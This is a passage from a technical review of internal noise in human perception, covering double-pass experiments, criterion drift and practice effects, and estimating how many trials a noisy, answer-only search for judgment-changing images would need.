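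Vilidaite and Baker tested the other two methods on a larger group of 46 people, excluding six who performed at chance in most conditions. Each person completed both tasks in a session of under an hour. People whose discrimination results indicated more internal noise gave less consistent answers in the double-pass task (a correlation of −0.68). The gain estimate had no significant correlation with consistency (−0.14). The discrimination and double-pass tasks therefore appear to measure the same property. The double-pass scores were also reliable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two halves of the data.

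The double-pass method also works when nobody knows how the brain represents the stimulus, as with faces or words, whereas contrast discrimination requires a well-understood response curve.

### Optics and gain

A change in gain can look like a change in noise even when white noise causes no suppression. Suppose internal noise arises after the eye has blurred the image. If the blur halves the contrast of fine stripes, an experimenter must add twice as much external noise contrast to match the same internal noise. The equivalent noise doubles, or quadruples if expressed as a variance, even though the observer's neurons are no noisier.

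Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, showed that such errors can be large. They tested five people with coarse stripes and with stripes 12 times finer, using contrast jitter as the external noise. The linear model fitted the thresholds well and implied that internal noise was about four times higher for the fine stripes. Contrast discrimination in the same people implied that it was only about 1.4 times higher. The constant Z rose 84-fold, which explained most of the apparent increase in noise.

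Blur from the eye's optics caused part of the loss of gain. It explained only a small part of the change in Z for four observers, whose pupils were about 3 millimeters wide. It explained about half of the change for the fifth, who was tested on a dimmer screen and had pupils about 5.5 millimeters wide, which blur fine detail more. Baldwin and colleagues attribute the rest to the nervous system, through either weaker input to the relevant neurons or suppression.

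Two experiments also cast doubt on the perceptual template model's use of noise that grows with the stimulus. One combined external noise with a separate suppressing pattern and favored a gain-control model instead. The other found that internal noise did not increase with contrast. Lu and his co-workers had themselves shown that the two models can predict the same thresholds in external noise, so threshold curves alone cannot show how much of this noise people have.

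### Small and large changes

Someone searching for a stimulus that changes a person's judgment can use the equivalent noise without knowing whether noise or low gain causes it, because either one makes small changes hard to detect. Constant noise therefore sets the smallest change worth testing. In Legge and colleagues' observers, d′ grew roughly with the square of contrast when there was no external noise. A target at a tenth of its threshold contrast would thus have a d′ of about 0.01, and an observer would pick the right interval on about 50.2% of trials.

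The smallest useful change also depends on what is already in the image. When the display contained the same stripes at 1% contrast, which is close to the detection threshold, Legge and colleagues' observers could detect an increase about half as large as the contrast they needed on a blank screen. At a base contrast of 25%, they needed an increase roughly twice as large as the contrast they needed on a blank screen.

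A searcher can overcome constant noise by making larger changes, but larger changes do not remove induced noise. The table below shows the agreement between two passes when the changes are random and have no average effect on the answer. It compares an observer with only constant noise to one who also has induced noise at 0.75 times the standard deviation that the changes produce in the decision variable.

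| Size of the random changes, relative to constant noise | Agreement with constant noise only | Agreement with induced noise as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 69% |
| 4 | 89% | 71% |
| 8 | 94% | 72% |

With induced noise, agreement levels off at about 72%, so making the random changes more than about twice as large as the constant noise adds little. A change that pushes consistently toward one answer can still produce much higher agreement, but the searcher has to find it first.

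The limit probably varies with the type of change. Baker and Meese's results suggest that random changes to individual pixels, like the steps in many label-only attacks, would mostly miss the mechanisms that determine a person's answer and might suppress their response. Changes confined to the features the person relies on should give more repeatable answers, as contrast jitter did.

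## Whether the variability can be averaged away

An experimenter who gets inconsistent answers to a stimulus can show it repeatedly and average the answers. If the noise is independent from trial to trial and centered on a stable value, the standard error of the average falls with the square root of the number of answers. Averaging four answers halves the error, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. People may not meet these conditions. An observer who is drowsy for half an hour could err in the same direction on many trials, and averaging would not remove an error that recurs every time the stimulus is shown.

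### Correlated answers

Suppose that each answer has a variance of σ² and that any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of N answers is then made up of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If N answers each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their mean has variance σ²/N when ρ is 0. When ρ is positive, the variance of the mean approaches ρσ² instead of zero as N grows. Averaging the N answers then reduces the variance only as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

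| Answers collected | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

At a ρ of 0.05, the first 20 answers are worth about 10 independent ones, and the next 980 add only about 9 more.

A correlation of 0.05 can come from modest differences between sessions. Suppose a person says "yes" to an image half the time overall, but the rate in a given session varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Answers within a session then have a correlation of 0.05. A hundred answers from one session would give as much information as 17 independent ones, while ten answers from each of ten sessions would give as much as 69.

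### Drifting criteria

The cap applies if the correlation between answers is the same however far apart in time they are. If the correlation fades with time, averaging more answers keeps reducing the noise, but more slowly.

Signal detection theory usually treats the criterion as fixed, but Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) let it drift in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*. In their model, the criterion's distance from its long-run average is *a* times its distance on the previous trial, plus a new random step. The fluctuations would be independent if *a* were 0, and the criterion would wander without returning to any center if *a* were 1. In 20 people who had each completed 2,790 trials, *a* ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, so a shift in the criterion would lose half its size in about 3 to 17 trials. This drift makes answers to identical stimuli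 more variable, so an experimenter who ignores it will underestimate d′.

How much drift reduces the information gained from repeated trials depends on their order. With an a of 0.9 and random steps with a variance of 0.2 in the model's units, both near the middle of the estimated ranges, drift supplies about a quarter of the variance behind each answer to a given stimulus. For a stimulus at the category boundary, 100 showings in a row then give only about as much information as 29 independent ones. If 50 other trials separate the showings, the correlation between answers practically disappears. A search that compares many candidates in shuffled order gets this spacing without extra trials. Alternating two versions of an image works slightly better, because drift shifts the answers to both and largely cancels out of the comparison.

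Vloeberghs and colleagues cite an example of slower drift, an experiment in which monkeys' hit and false-alarm rates shifted over a session of several hours. Such drift would distort an estimate of how often an observer says "yes" more than it would distort a comparison of candidates from the same session.

Researchers disagree about how much human criteria vary. *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks* (Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015) describes two studies of word memory with opposite results. One tested people on groups of one, two or four words and assumed that extra words average out noise in the memories but not in the criterion. It concluded that criterion noise was large. The other combined confidence ratings with a four-way forced choice and found almost no criterion noise.

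If the assumption about averaging is right, showing a stimulus several times before asking for one answer averages only the noise in how the observer encodes the stimulus. Asking after every showing also averages criterion noise, provided the answers are far enough apart in time.

Correlated answers can also make an experimenter overconfident. In *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior* (2011), Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann simulated observers whose behavior changed over time. The usual confidence intervals were too narrow, even with more trials.

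Not every experiment has this problem. In *Self–other discrimination in face recognition depending on personal familiarity* (2026), every participant's answers varied almost exactly as much as independent trials would. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (2026) reports simulations in which departures from independence had to be quite large to matter. In one, the observer's true value varied as much between trials as it did between people, and this only slightly affected the estimated uncertainty. However, if the value changed independently on every trial, the answers would have stayed uncorrelated, so the simulation would provide little evidence about slow drift.

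### Slow noise and noise of varying size

Baker and Richard (2019), in *Dynamic properties of internal noise probed by modulating binocular rivalry*, studied how internal noise changes from second to second. When the two eyes see conflicting patterns, perception switches between them every few seconds. Five observers continuously reported which of two striped patches they saw while the contrast of each patch varied at random. Each random sequence ran twice. When contrast stayed constant, the two sets of reports matched 53% of the time, close to chance. Varying the contrast raised this to at most 72%, with the largest effect when each cycle took about eight seconds.

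Baker and Richard then added different kinds of internal noise to a standard model of rivalry. With white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, the model could not reproduce both the consistency of the reports and the time between switches. The model fit best with noise whose amplitude was inversely proportional to frequency. It also correctly predicted that reports would be more consistent if one patch gained contrast whenever the other lost it.

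Averaging over a longer period reduces this kind of noise much less than it reduces white noise, because a longer period includes slower and larger fluctuations. But the simulated trials lasted only a minute, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds over an hour of separate judgments.

The size of the noise can vary too. Ranjan, Moon and Goris (2026), in *Confidence in perceptual estimates reveals that sensory noise is doubly stochastic*, asked people to estimate a stimulus's orientation and say whether they were confident. Confident estimates were more accurate even when contrast, duration and the other conditions were the same. A model with a single source of randomness could not explain this. Explaining it required assuming that the amount of noise varies and that people partly know when it is high. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal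 modes* (2023) found that such variation can persist, with people's tendency to answer in line with the stimulus correlated across about three successive trials.

Noise of varying size still averages out if it has no consistent direction, but a plain average needs more trials than a weighted one to reach the same precision. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on half of the trials and 2 on the other half. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance would then match the precision of a plain average with 36% fewer trials. This assumes the experimenter knows the noise level on every trial, and a confidence report is only a rough guide to it.

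Brain rhythms are fast enough that their effects largely average out across trials. A cycle of the alpha rhythm lasts about a tenth of a second, so its phase is effectively random from one trial to the next. Pilipenko and colleagues found that d′ averaged 1.54 and differed by about 0.21 between the best and worst phases. Hits rose and false alarms fell at the best phase, as expected if internal noise was lower. The effect was statistically significant in three of the six observers individually, and several earlier studies found no effect of alpha phase on detection. Presenting every stimulus at the best phase would save only about one trial in eight.

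### Neurons, receptors and optics

Neri's 2010 survey of double-pass results, *How inherently noisy is human sensory processing?*, suggests that observers may combine the responses of many noisy neurons, including some that are useless for the task, and that the summed noise could be enough to change an answer. But Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, point out that noise averages out if it is independent across neurons. They simulated a network that located an object from sight and sound. As they added output neurons, the effect of random firing on the network's estimates almost vanished.

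The formula for correlated answers also applies to neurons, so even a small correlation between them limits how much noise a large population can average out. Noise that affects behavior must therefore be shared by many neurons or arise after the brain has combined their responses.

*Estimating the contribution of early and late noise in vision* (Malo, Esteve-Taboada and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of vision to separate early noise, which arises roughly in the eye's receptors, from noise at later stages. Thresholds alone can separate the two only if the experiment includes strong external noise, but full psychometric functions can do so without any. The estimated early noise was much lower than a detailed simulation of the retina predicts for the receptors, which fits the idea that the first stages of vision reduce noise from the retina. Because later processing is nonlinear, early noise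 can shift an observer's average response as well as make responses more variable. Averaging repeated responses does not remove that shift, but someone optimizing a stimulus does not need to remove it, because the goal is to change how the observer usually answers.

Blur in the eye can also be mistaken for internal noise. In *Internal noise may not be so internal*, Ng, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured the optics of 16 people's eyes while testing their color and motion vision with the equivalent-noise method. Participants wore their usual glasses or contact lenses, and those with larger remaining focusing errors tended to have higher estimates of internal noise in both tasks. For motion, the relevant errors were tiny distortions that did not visibly blur the image. A fixed focusing error affects every presentation of a stimulus in the same way, so it would not make answers inconsistent,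 and averaging would not remove it.

### Errors from imperfect computation

Beck and colleagues argue that much of the variability attributed to noise comes from imperfect but deterministic computation. Their first example is a politician who hires two polling firms, one that asks 900 people a week and one that asks 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9 and the smaller one 0.1. A politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might weight them equally. If true support is a constant 60%, equal weighting raises the standard deviation of the weekly estimate from 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points. It adds no randomness, but it gives the small poll's sampling error more influence on the estimate.

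The effect can be much larger in vision. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that judged the tilt of a striped patch with slight noise in each pixel. One detector looked for stripes of the right width, and the other for stripes half as wide. When both were scaled to the same average response, the second detector's responses had a standard deviation 54 times as large as the first's. Without the pixel noise, neither detector's responses would have varied.

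Imperfect computation can also cause errors without internal noise. Handwritten 2s form a complicated, curved set in the space of possible images. A program might approximate this set with straight segments around a few examples. If someone rotates a 2 far enough, it can end up closer to the approximation for 3s, and the program will misread it every time. Beck and colleagues think the brain must also use approximations, because exact solutions to problems such as object recognition would take too long to compute.

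Repetition averages out amplified noise, but it may take many trials. If the standard deviation is 54 times as large, the same precision requires about 2,900 times as many trials. Averaging does not correct the misread 2 and only makes the wrong reading look more certain.

Double-pass experiments test part of this argument. A deterministic computation gives the same answer to the same input, so it cannot by itself explain why people respond differently when a stimulus is repeated. The noise ratios of around 1 measured near threshold are therefore hard to reconcile with Beck and colleagues' view that internal noise matters little, unless imperfect computation greatly amplifies that noise. Double-pass experiments cannot distinguish noise that was large from the start from noise that was amplified. The argument is strongest for complex tasks such as object recognition, where double-pass data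 are scarce.

An optimizer can exploit errors that depend on the stimulus. Suppose a person misjudges 30% of a set of 100 images. If every image has the same 30% chance of error at each showing, no image is a better target than another. If the errors come entirely from imperfect computation, the person misjudges the same 30 images every time, and one pass is enough to find them all. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, but agreement between passes would be 58% in the first and 100% in the second. Real observers fall in between. Because recurring errors were similar across White and Burge's observers, changes that strengthen one person's errors might also work on other people.

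### Practice

If practice reduced internal noise, an experimenter could use fewer trials by training participants first. Gold and colleagues concluded that noise hardly changes with practice, but their double-pass results for people learning faces and textures are less clear. The table compares the first and last of six sessions. Thresholds are in units of energy, so a 14-fold drop is a 3.7-fold drop in contrast threshold. The last column shows how much of each drop the change in noise would explain if it were real.

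| Observer | Drop in threshold energy | Internal noise variance relative to external, first and last session | Drop that the change in noise would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, observer 1 | 8.2-fold | 11.3 to 4.1 | 2.4-fold |
| Faces, observer 2 | 2.7-fold | 18.2 to 8.7 | 2.0-fold |
| Textures, observer 1 | 14-fold | 2.0 to 1.1 | 1.5-fold |
| Textures, observer 2 | 12.5-fold | 2.9 to 1.9 | 1.3-fold |

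Relative noise was lower at the end for all four observers, and each difference was at least twice its standard error. But Gold and colleagues saw no systematic decline across the sessions, and the individual estimates were imprecise. The results still show that lower noise cannot explain most of the learning with textures. In a separate experiment, equivalent noise stayed about the same, apart from a small drop in one observer, while efficiency rose as much as fourfold.

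Jones, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Reduction of internal noise in auditory perceptual learning*, found the opposite. Fifteen listeners judged which of two tones was higher in four daily sessions of 1,600 trials. The tones were close to 1,000 Hz, with random frequency shifts as external noise. Internal noise fell from 4.52 to 2.93 Hz, and all four methods of estimating it, including double-pass, showed a decline. Efficiency did not change significantly. A drop of this size would more than halve the number of repetitions needed for a given precision. Two highly experienced listeners, one of them an author, had internal noise of only about 1 Hz.

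The tasks may account for some of the disagreement. Someone learning to tell ten textures apart can improve a great deal by finding out which parts of each image matter, while a listener comparing two pure tones has less to discover. Jones and colleagues also dispute the earlier interpretation. A viewer who learns to ignore uninformative parts of an image lets less external noise into the decision, so they argue that if the ratio of internal to external noise stays the same, internal noise must have fallen too.

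Measured noise can fall even when neurons become no less noisy. Jones and colleagues trained a simple network on the tone task by changing only how strongly it weighted 60 simulated frequency channels. Its internal noise fell on all four measures. This supports Beck and colleagues' view that better computation can reduce variability. It also means that training participants could change which stimuli they misjudge, so a stimulus optimized on trained observers might not work on untrained ones.

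## Calculating how many trials the noise costs

An experimenter who has measured an observer's internal noise can use fairly simple statistics to calculate how many trials a search will need. The number depends on how the search uses each response. A method that must evaluate every candidate reliably can require thousands of trials per step, while a method that pools weak evidence from many different stimuli may need fewer than 200.

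### Comparing two versions of a stimulus

Suppose that an observer calls one version of an image a dog on 50% of trials and another version on 55%. The usual formula for the number of trials needed to tell the two apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of trials for each version and p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equally effective versions to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 55%, the term in square brackets is 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,560.

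The number of trials needed to distinguish two response rates is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between them. Distinguishing 50% from 51% therefore takes about 25 times as many trials as distinguishing rates five percentage points apart.

A search can use a lower standard of evidence than a scientific test because it only has to pick the better version more often than not. The last column of the table gives the number of trials needed to pick the better version 90% of the time.

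| Response rates | Trials per version for a significance test | Trials per version to pick the better one 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 | 12 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 80 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 330 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 | 8,200 |

The design of Elsayed and colleagues allows 1,100 choices an hour. At that rate, the test of 50% against 55% would take almost three hours, and the test of 50% against 51% would take about 71 hours. A search that makes small changes and tests each one properly is therefore impractical with people.

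Showing both versions in the same trial and asking which looks more like a dog halves the number of trials needed near the category boundary. But each trial then shows two images, so the total number of images shown stays the same.

### Estimating a direction of change

A searcher can test many random changes to an image, rather than one particular change, and use the responses to estimate which direction of change favors "dog" over "cat." Each trial adds a random perturbation to the same starting image. The searcher multiplies the perturbation by +1 if the observer answers "dog" and by −1 if the observer answers "cat," then sums the results over all trials. Changes that favor "dog" accumulate in the sum, and changes that make no difference mostly cancel out.

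The quality of the estimate is its cosine with the true gradient, C. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are identical, and 0 means that the estimate is useless. If C is 0.5, a small step in the estimated direction moves the observer's decision variable half as far as an equally long step in the best direction. For an image with d adjustable numbers, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the number of trials as

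n ≈ C²(d − 1) / ((1 − C²)α²)

Here α is the average product of the answer (+1 or −1) and the component of the perturbation along the true gradient, in standard deviations, so it measures how closely the answers follow that component. The formula comes from comparing the true direction's average contribution, α per trial, with the random error in the other d − 1 directions, which has variance 1/n in each direction after averaging over the trials. Simulations in the same paper agree with the approximation.

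For a noise-free observer at the category boundary, α² is 2/π, or 0.64. With d = 100 and C = 0.5, the formula gives 99 / (3 × 0.64), or about 52 trials.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the formula for classifiers with random outputs. Applying it to a person requires a model of the person's noise. The simplest is a linear observer, whose decision variable changes in proportion to the perturbation. Let β be the standard deviation that the perturbations cause in the decision variable, c the standard deviation of the constant noise, and m the ratio of induced noise to β. The total variance is then β² + m²β² + c². The answers follow the perturbation less closely as this total grows, and α² falls by the factor

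1 + m² + (c/β)²

The number of trials rises by the same factor. The table uses m = 1.3, close to the average noise ratio in Neri's survey of double-pass experiments, and again takes d = 100 and C = 0.5.

| Spread caused by the perturbations | Factor | Trials needed | Agreement if the same trials are repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal noise | 1 | 52 | 100% |
| β = 10c | 2.7 | 140 | 62% |
| β = 2c | 2.9 | 150 | 61% |
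| β = c | 3.7 | 190 | 59% |
| β = c/2 | 6.7 | 350 | 55% |
| β = c/10 | 103 | 5,300 | 50.3% |

At the noise level typical of threshold experiments, estimating a direction therefore takes about three or four times as many trials as it would with a noise-free observer, provided the perturbations are at least as strong as the constant noise. If they are a tenth as strong, it takes about 100 times as many. With an m of 0.75, the lower estimate from Burgess's experiments, it would take about 130 trials at β = c.

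The factor also equals 1 + r², where r is the noise ratio for these perturbations. It is the reciprocal of the correlation between the decision variables on two passes. A searcher can therefore predict the factor from a short double-pass experiment that uses the same kind of perturbation as the search, without measuring constant and induced noise separately. When agreement between passes is close to 50%, though, a small error in measuring it produces a large error in the predicted factor.

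### The size of the perturbations

The table is a reason to make the perturbations large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend this for noisy classifiers too, since smaller perturbations produce noisier answers. The curvature of the category boundary limits how large the perturbations can be. The estimate assumes that the boundary is roughly flat over their range, and a large perturbation may reach a region where a different change would be best. With people, a strong perturbation may also hide the image or suppress the response to it.

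The calculation also assumes that induced noise depends on the strength of the perturbations. It might instead depend on the contrast of the image itself, which is there on every trial. If k is the standard deviation of this noise, it acts just like extra constant noise, and the factor becomes

1 + (c² + k²)/β²

With a k of three times c, estimating the direction would take about 570 trials at β = c and 52,000 at β = c/10. At β = 10c it would take 57, because larger perturbations can overpower noise that does not grow with them. Under this assumption, small changes therefore require more trials and large ones fewer. The double-pass experiments in earlier sections mostly varied random patterns or whole images, so we cannot use them to determine which assumption fits perturbations of a fixed photograph.

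### The number of dimensions

The number of trials is also proportional to d − 1. A 224-by-224 color image contains about 150,000 numbers. Estimating a direction among all of them with a cosine of 0.5 would take about 79,000 trials without noise and about 290,000 at β = c, which is 11 days of continuous answers. If the searcher varies only 20 features, such as the proportions of a face, it would take about 37 trials at β = c. Reducing the number of dimensions can save far more trials than eliminating the observer's noise, as long as the remaining dimensions include changes that affect the judgment.

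The number of trials can also grow with d under other search methods. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries an attacker needs to cause half of the errors that someone with full knowledge of a classifier could cause. For one type of simple neural network on a synthetic task, they prove that this number grows at least in proportion to d, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. They argue that the attacker does not know which of many possible category boundaries the classifier has learned, and each query can rule out only some of them.

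A yes/no answer without noise carries at most one bit of information. If noise reverses one answer in seven, the maximum falls to 0.41 bits, which would multiply this type of bound on the number of trials by about 2.4. An answer that is right only 54% of the time carries about 0.005 bits, so the attacker would need more than 200 of them to obtain one bit.

### Repeating a perturbation or trying a new one

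Showing each perturbation several times makes the response to it more certain but leaves fewer trials for other perturbations. Whether the repetition is worthwhile depends on agreement, A.

Suppose that the searcher shows each perturbation K times and averages the K answers. The average follows the true direction exactly as well as a single answer does, so α stays the same. What changes is the random error from the other directions, which depends on the mean square of the averaged answers. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the product of two answers to the same stimulus is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so its average is 2A − 1. The mean square of the average of K answers is therefore

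[1 + (K − 1)(2A − 1)] / K

The number of different perturbations needed falls by this factor, but each one now takes K trials. The total number of trials is thus multiplied by

1 + (K − 1)(2A − 1)

| Showings of each perturbation | A = 50% | A = 62% | A = 75% | A = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |

The factor is never below 1, so repetition cannot improve this estimate for a given number of trials. At an agreement of 62%, showing each perturbation ten times reduces the number of perturbations needed from 140 to 44, but roughly triples the number of trials, from 140 to 440. Repetition requires no extra trials only when the answers are completely random, and then no number of trials will reveal a direction.

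Majority voting is worse than averaging because it discards the margin, so a vote of two to one counts as much as three to zero. With three showings and almost random answers, voting requires about a third more trials than averaging.

Criterion drift is another reason to prefer new perturbations. When every trial has its own random perturbation, a tendency to say "dog" that persists across trials multiplies unrelated perturbations, so its effects largely cancel in the sum.

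These results assume that a new stimulus takes no more work to prepare than an old one, which is usually true when a computer generates the stimuli.

### Learning from one answer at a time

Statisticians reached a similar conclusion long before anyone attacked a neural network. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who wants to find the stimulus level at which a response occurs with a chosen probability, but who sees only whether each trial produced a response. To find the point on a line from cat to dog at which an observer says "dog" half the time, the experimenter starts with a guess and adjusts it after every trial:

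new level = old level + a × (0.5 − y)

Here y is 1 if the answer was "dog" and 0 if it was "cat," so each "dog" moves the next image toward the cat end and each "cat" moves it toward the dog end. The step size a shrinks over time, for instance as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these step sizes is infinite, so the procedure can recover from a poor first guess. The sum of their squares is finite, which limits the accumulated effect of the noise.

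Robbins and Monro proved that the levels converge on the right point without any assumption about the exact shape of the response curve. One trial at each level is enough. They mention that an experimenter could make several observations at a level before moving on, but only because this is more convenient in some applications.

With the best choice of step sizes, the standard error after N trials approaches 1.25σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the internal noise in the units of the line. About 160 trials would locate the boundary to within a tenth of σ. Grouping the trials, say in tens, gives the same precision in the long run, because the average of ten answers has a tenth of the variance but the experimenter makes a tenth as many adjustments. Grouping is worse early on, when the level is far from the boundary and the first answer would have been enough to show which way to move.

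Kiefer and Wolfowitz extended the idea in 1952 to finding the level that produces the strongest response. As *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* describes, their method takes one noisy measurement slightly above the current level and one slightly below, divides the difference in response by the distance between the two levels, and moves toward the higher response. The distance has to shrink as the search continues, or the estimated slope will be biased. But shrinking it also shrinks the difference between the two responses without reducing the noise.

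A search that has to estimate the gradient from noisy responses converges more slowly than one with noisy measurements of the gradient itself. According to Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, its distance from the best setting generally shrinks with the inverse cube root of the number of steps, rather than the inverse square root. Halving the distance therefore takes eight times as many steps instead of four.

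The standard version of the method changes the adjustable numbers one at a time, so each step takes two measurements per number. Spall's version changes all of them together by random amounts and takes only two measurements per step. Under fairly general conditions, the two methods are equally accurate after the same number of steps, so with 100 adjustable numbers Spall's version needs one-hundredth as many measurements. In a field test that located buried objects from electrical readings, Spall's version finished in about four minutes, and Spall estimates that the one-at-a-time method would have taken six or seven hours.

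Two answers give very little information about the best direction. For the linear observer at β = c, a direction estimated from two trials in 100 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with the true gradient. The method still works because the useful part of each step adds up while the errors point in different directions. If the gradient stays roughly the same, 95 small steps, each based on two answers, move the image about as well as one large step based on 190 answers.

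Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of queries per step in an existing label-only attack on a classifier without noise. Using up to five times as many queries to estimate each direction improved every step but hardly changed the attack's success for a given total number of queries. A searcher therefore doesn't need to choose C very carefully.

### When repetition is needed

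A method that treats each answer as final, as bisection does, needs repeated trials. If noise reversed one answer in seven at every point, ten single answers would all be correct only about 21% of the time. Taking the majority of nine answers at each step would raise this to about 96%, but would use 90 trials instead of ten.

Real observers are less predictable than this example because their reliability depends on how far the stimulus is from the boundary. At the start of the search, the midpoint may be so clearly a cat that one answer is enough. At a tenth of σ from the boundary, the observer gives the more common answer only 54% of the time, and identifying the correct side with 95% confidence takes about 420 trials. At a hundredth of σ, it takes about 42,000. The searcher therefore needs a rule for stopping when the midpoint is close enough. With 420 trials, the method of Robbins and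 Monro could locate the boundary with a standard error of 0.06σ.

Methods that accept or reject one small step at a time have a similar problem. The Boundary Attack must keep its image misclassified, but a wrong answer can lead it to accept an image on the wrong side of the boundary, and later steps start from that image.

Some of these methods don't need dependable answers, though. One kind of search compares the current image with a slightly altered one and keeps whichever gets the better response. If the response rates are 50% and 54%, a single answer to each image identifies the better one only about 52% of the time, but the search still advances at about 4% of its noise-free speed. Ten answers to each image identify the better one about 57% of the time, which makes each comparison about 3.5 times as productive but takes ten times as many trials. Single answers therefore give more progress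 per trial, provided that a wrong choice is easy to reverse.

### Re-evaluation in evolutionary search

Researchers in evolutionary search, which keeps a set of candidates and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones, have studied the same choice. A common remedy for noise is resampling, which means averaging several evaluations of each candidate. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes versions that keep the number of evaluations constant and others that change it during the search. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) proves that a sufficiently large constant number can preserve the fast convergence of a noise-free search, but only if the noise fades quickly enough near the optimum. A search for a person's category boundary does not meet this condition, because internal noise makes answers least repeatable there.

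The current candidate can also be re-evaluated each time a new one is compared with it. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that this seems likely to smooth out noise but requires more evaluations, and that its usefulness was not yet clear. Most mathematical work on noisy evolutionary search has nevertheless assumed re-evaluation, out of concern that one lucky score could otherwise keep a poor candidate in place for a long time.

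Antipov and Doerr (2024) show in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that this concern can be misplaced. They analyze a simple search on strings of n zeros and ones, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. At each step, the search randomly alters the current string and keeps the new one if its score is no lower. In one of their noise models, each evaluation has probability q of scoring a copy of the string with one random digit changed.

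If the search changes one digit at a time and keeps the first score of the current string without re-evaluating it, it finds the best string in at most about (1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² steps on average. For n = 100, this limit is 10,000 steps without noise and 60,000 when noise affects half of all evaluations. If the search does re-evaluate the current string, it becomes impractically slow on long strings unless the noise rate is tiny, on the order of log(n)/n².

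Re-evaluation lets noise cause harm at every step. If noise changes a digit near the start of a good string, the string's score drops sharply, and the search may then replace it with a much worse one. Without re-evaluation, a wrong score can enter only with a newly accepted string. The chance of this is at most about 2q/n per step. The search then has a chance of at least (1 − q)/n per step of returning to a correct score by finding a string good enough to replace the mis-scored one.

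Antipov and Doerr expect similar results for other standard test problems, but their setting differs from a search on people. Their scores have many levels, so a better string can overtake one with an undeservedly high score. A single yes/no answer has only two levels, so once an image has received a lucky "dog," a better image can match its score but never exceed it. A search on people that stored old answers would need ratings or response rates instead of single yes/no answers.

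### Checking the final stimulus

Every search must end with repeated trials to show that the chosen stimulus works, but a strong effect needs few of them. With the same 5% significance and 80% power as before, showing that observers answer "dog" to an image more than half the time takes about 20 trials if the true rate is 80%, and about 190 if it is 60%.

The check has to use new answers because a search selects images partly by luck. Suppose that an observer has a 50% chance of answering "dog" to each of 100 images and judges each one 20 times. The image with the most "dog" answers will typically have about 15 or 16, an apparent rate of about 77%. On new trials, its rate will return to about 50%.

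### Limits on any search by comparison

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive limits on how far a cleverer method could reduce these trial counts if it learns only which of two options is better. They have human observers in mind, and give the example of an optician who changes a lens and asks "better or worse?"

In their model, the probability of a correct comparison is at least

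1/2 + μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ − 1)

up to some maximum. The term |f(x) − f(y)| is the true difference between the two options, and μ and κ describe the noise. If κ is 1, the comparison is equally reliable however similar the options are. If κ is 2, reliability falls toward chance in proportion to the difference. Gaussian internal noise corresponds to a κ of 2, as in Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a standard model of how people compare pairs.

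An observer who presses the wrong button at random is much less of an obstacle than one who becomes uncertain as the options become more similar. In the first case, κ is 1 and the remaining error can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons. In the second, κ is 2 and no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than √(d/T), where T is the number of comparisons. At that rate, cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons. With noisy measurements of the gradient, it would take only ten times as many.

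Jamieson and colleagues prove the same √(d/T) limit for noisy numerical scores as for comparisons, so asking people which image looks more like a dog need not give a slower rate than asking for a rating. Their method uses only comparisons and comes within a factor of about d of the limit. It changes one randomly chosen number at a time and repeats each comparison until the answer is clear, which takes on the order of 1/(p − ½)² trials when the observer is correct with probability p. They note that this repetition is known to be inefficient and suggest a better procedure for use in practice.

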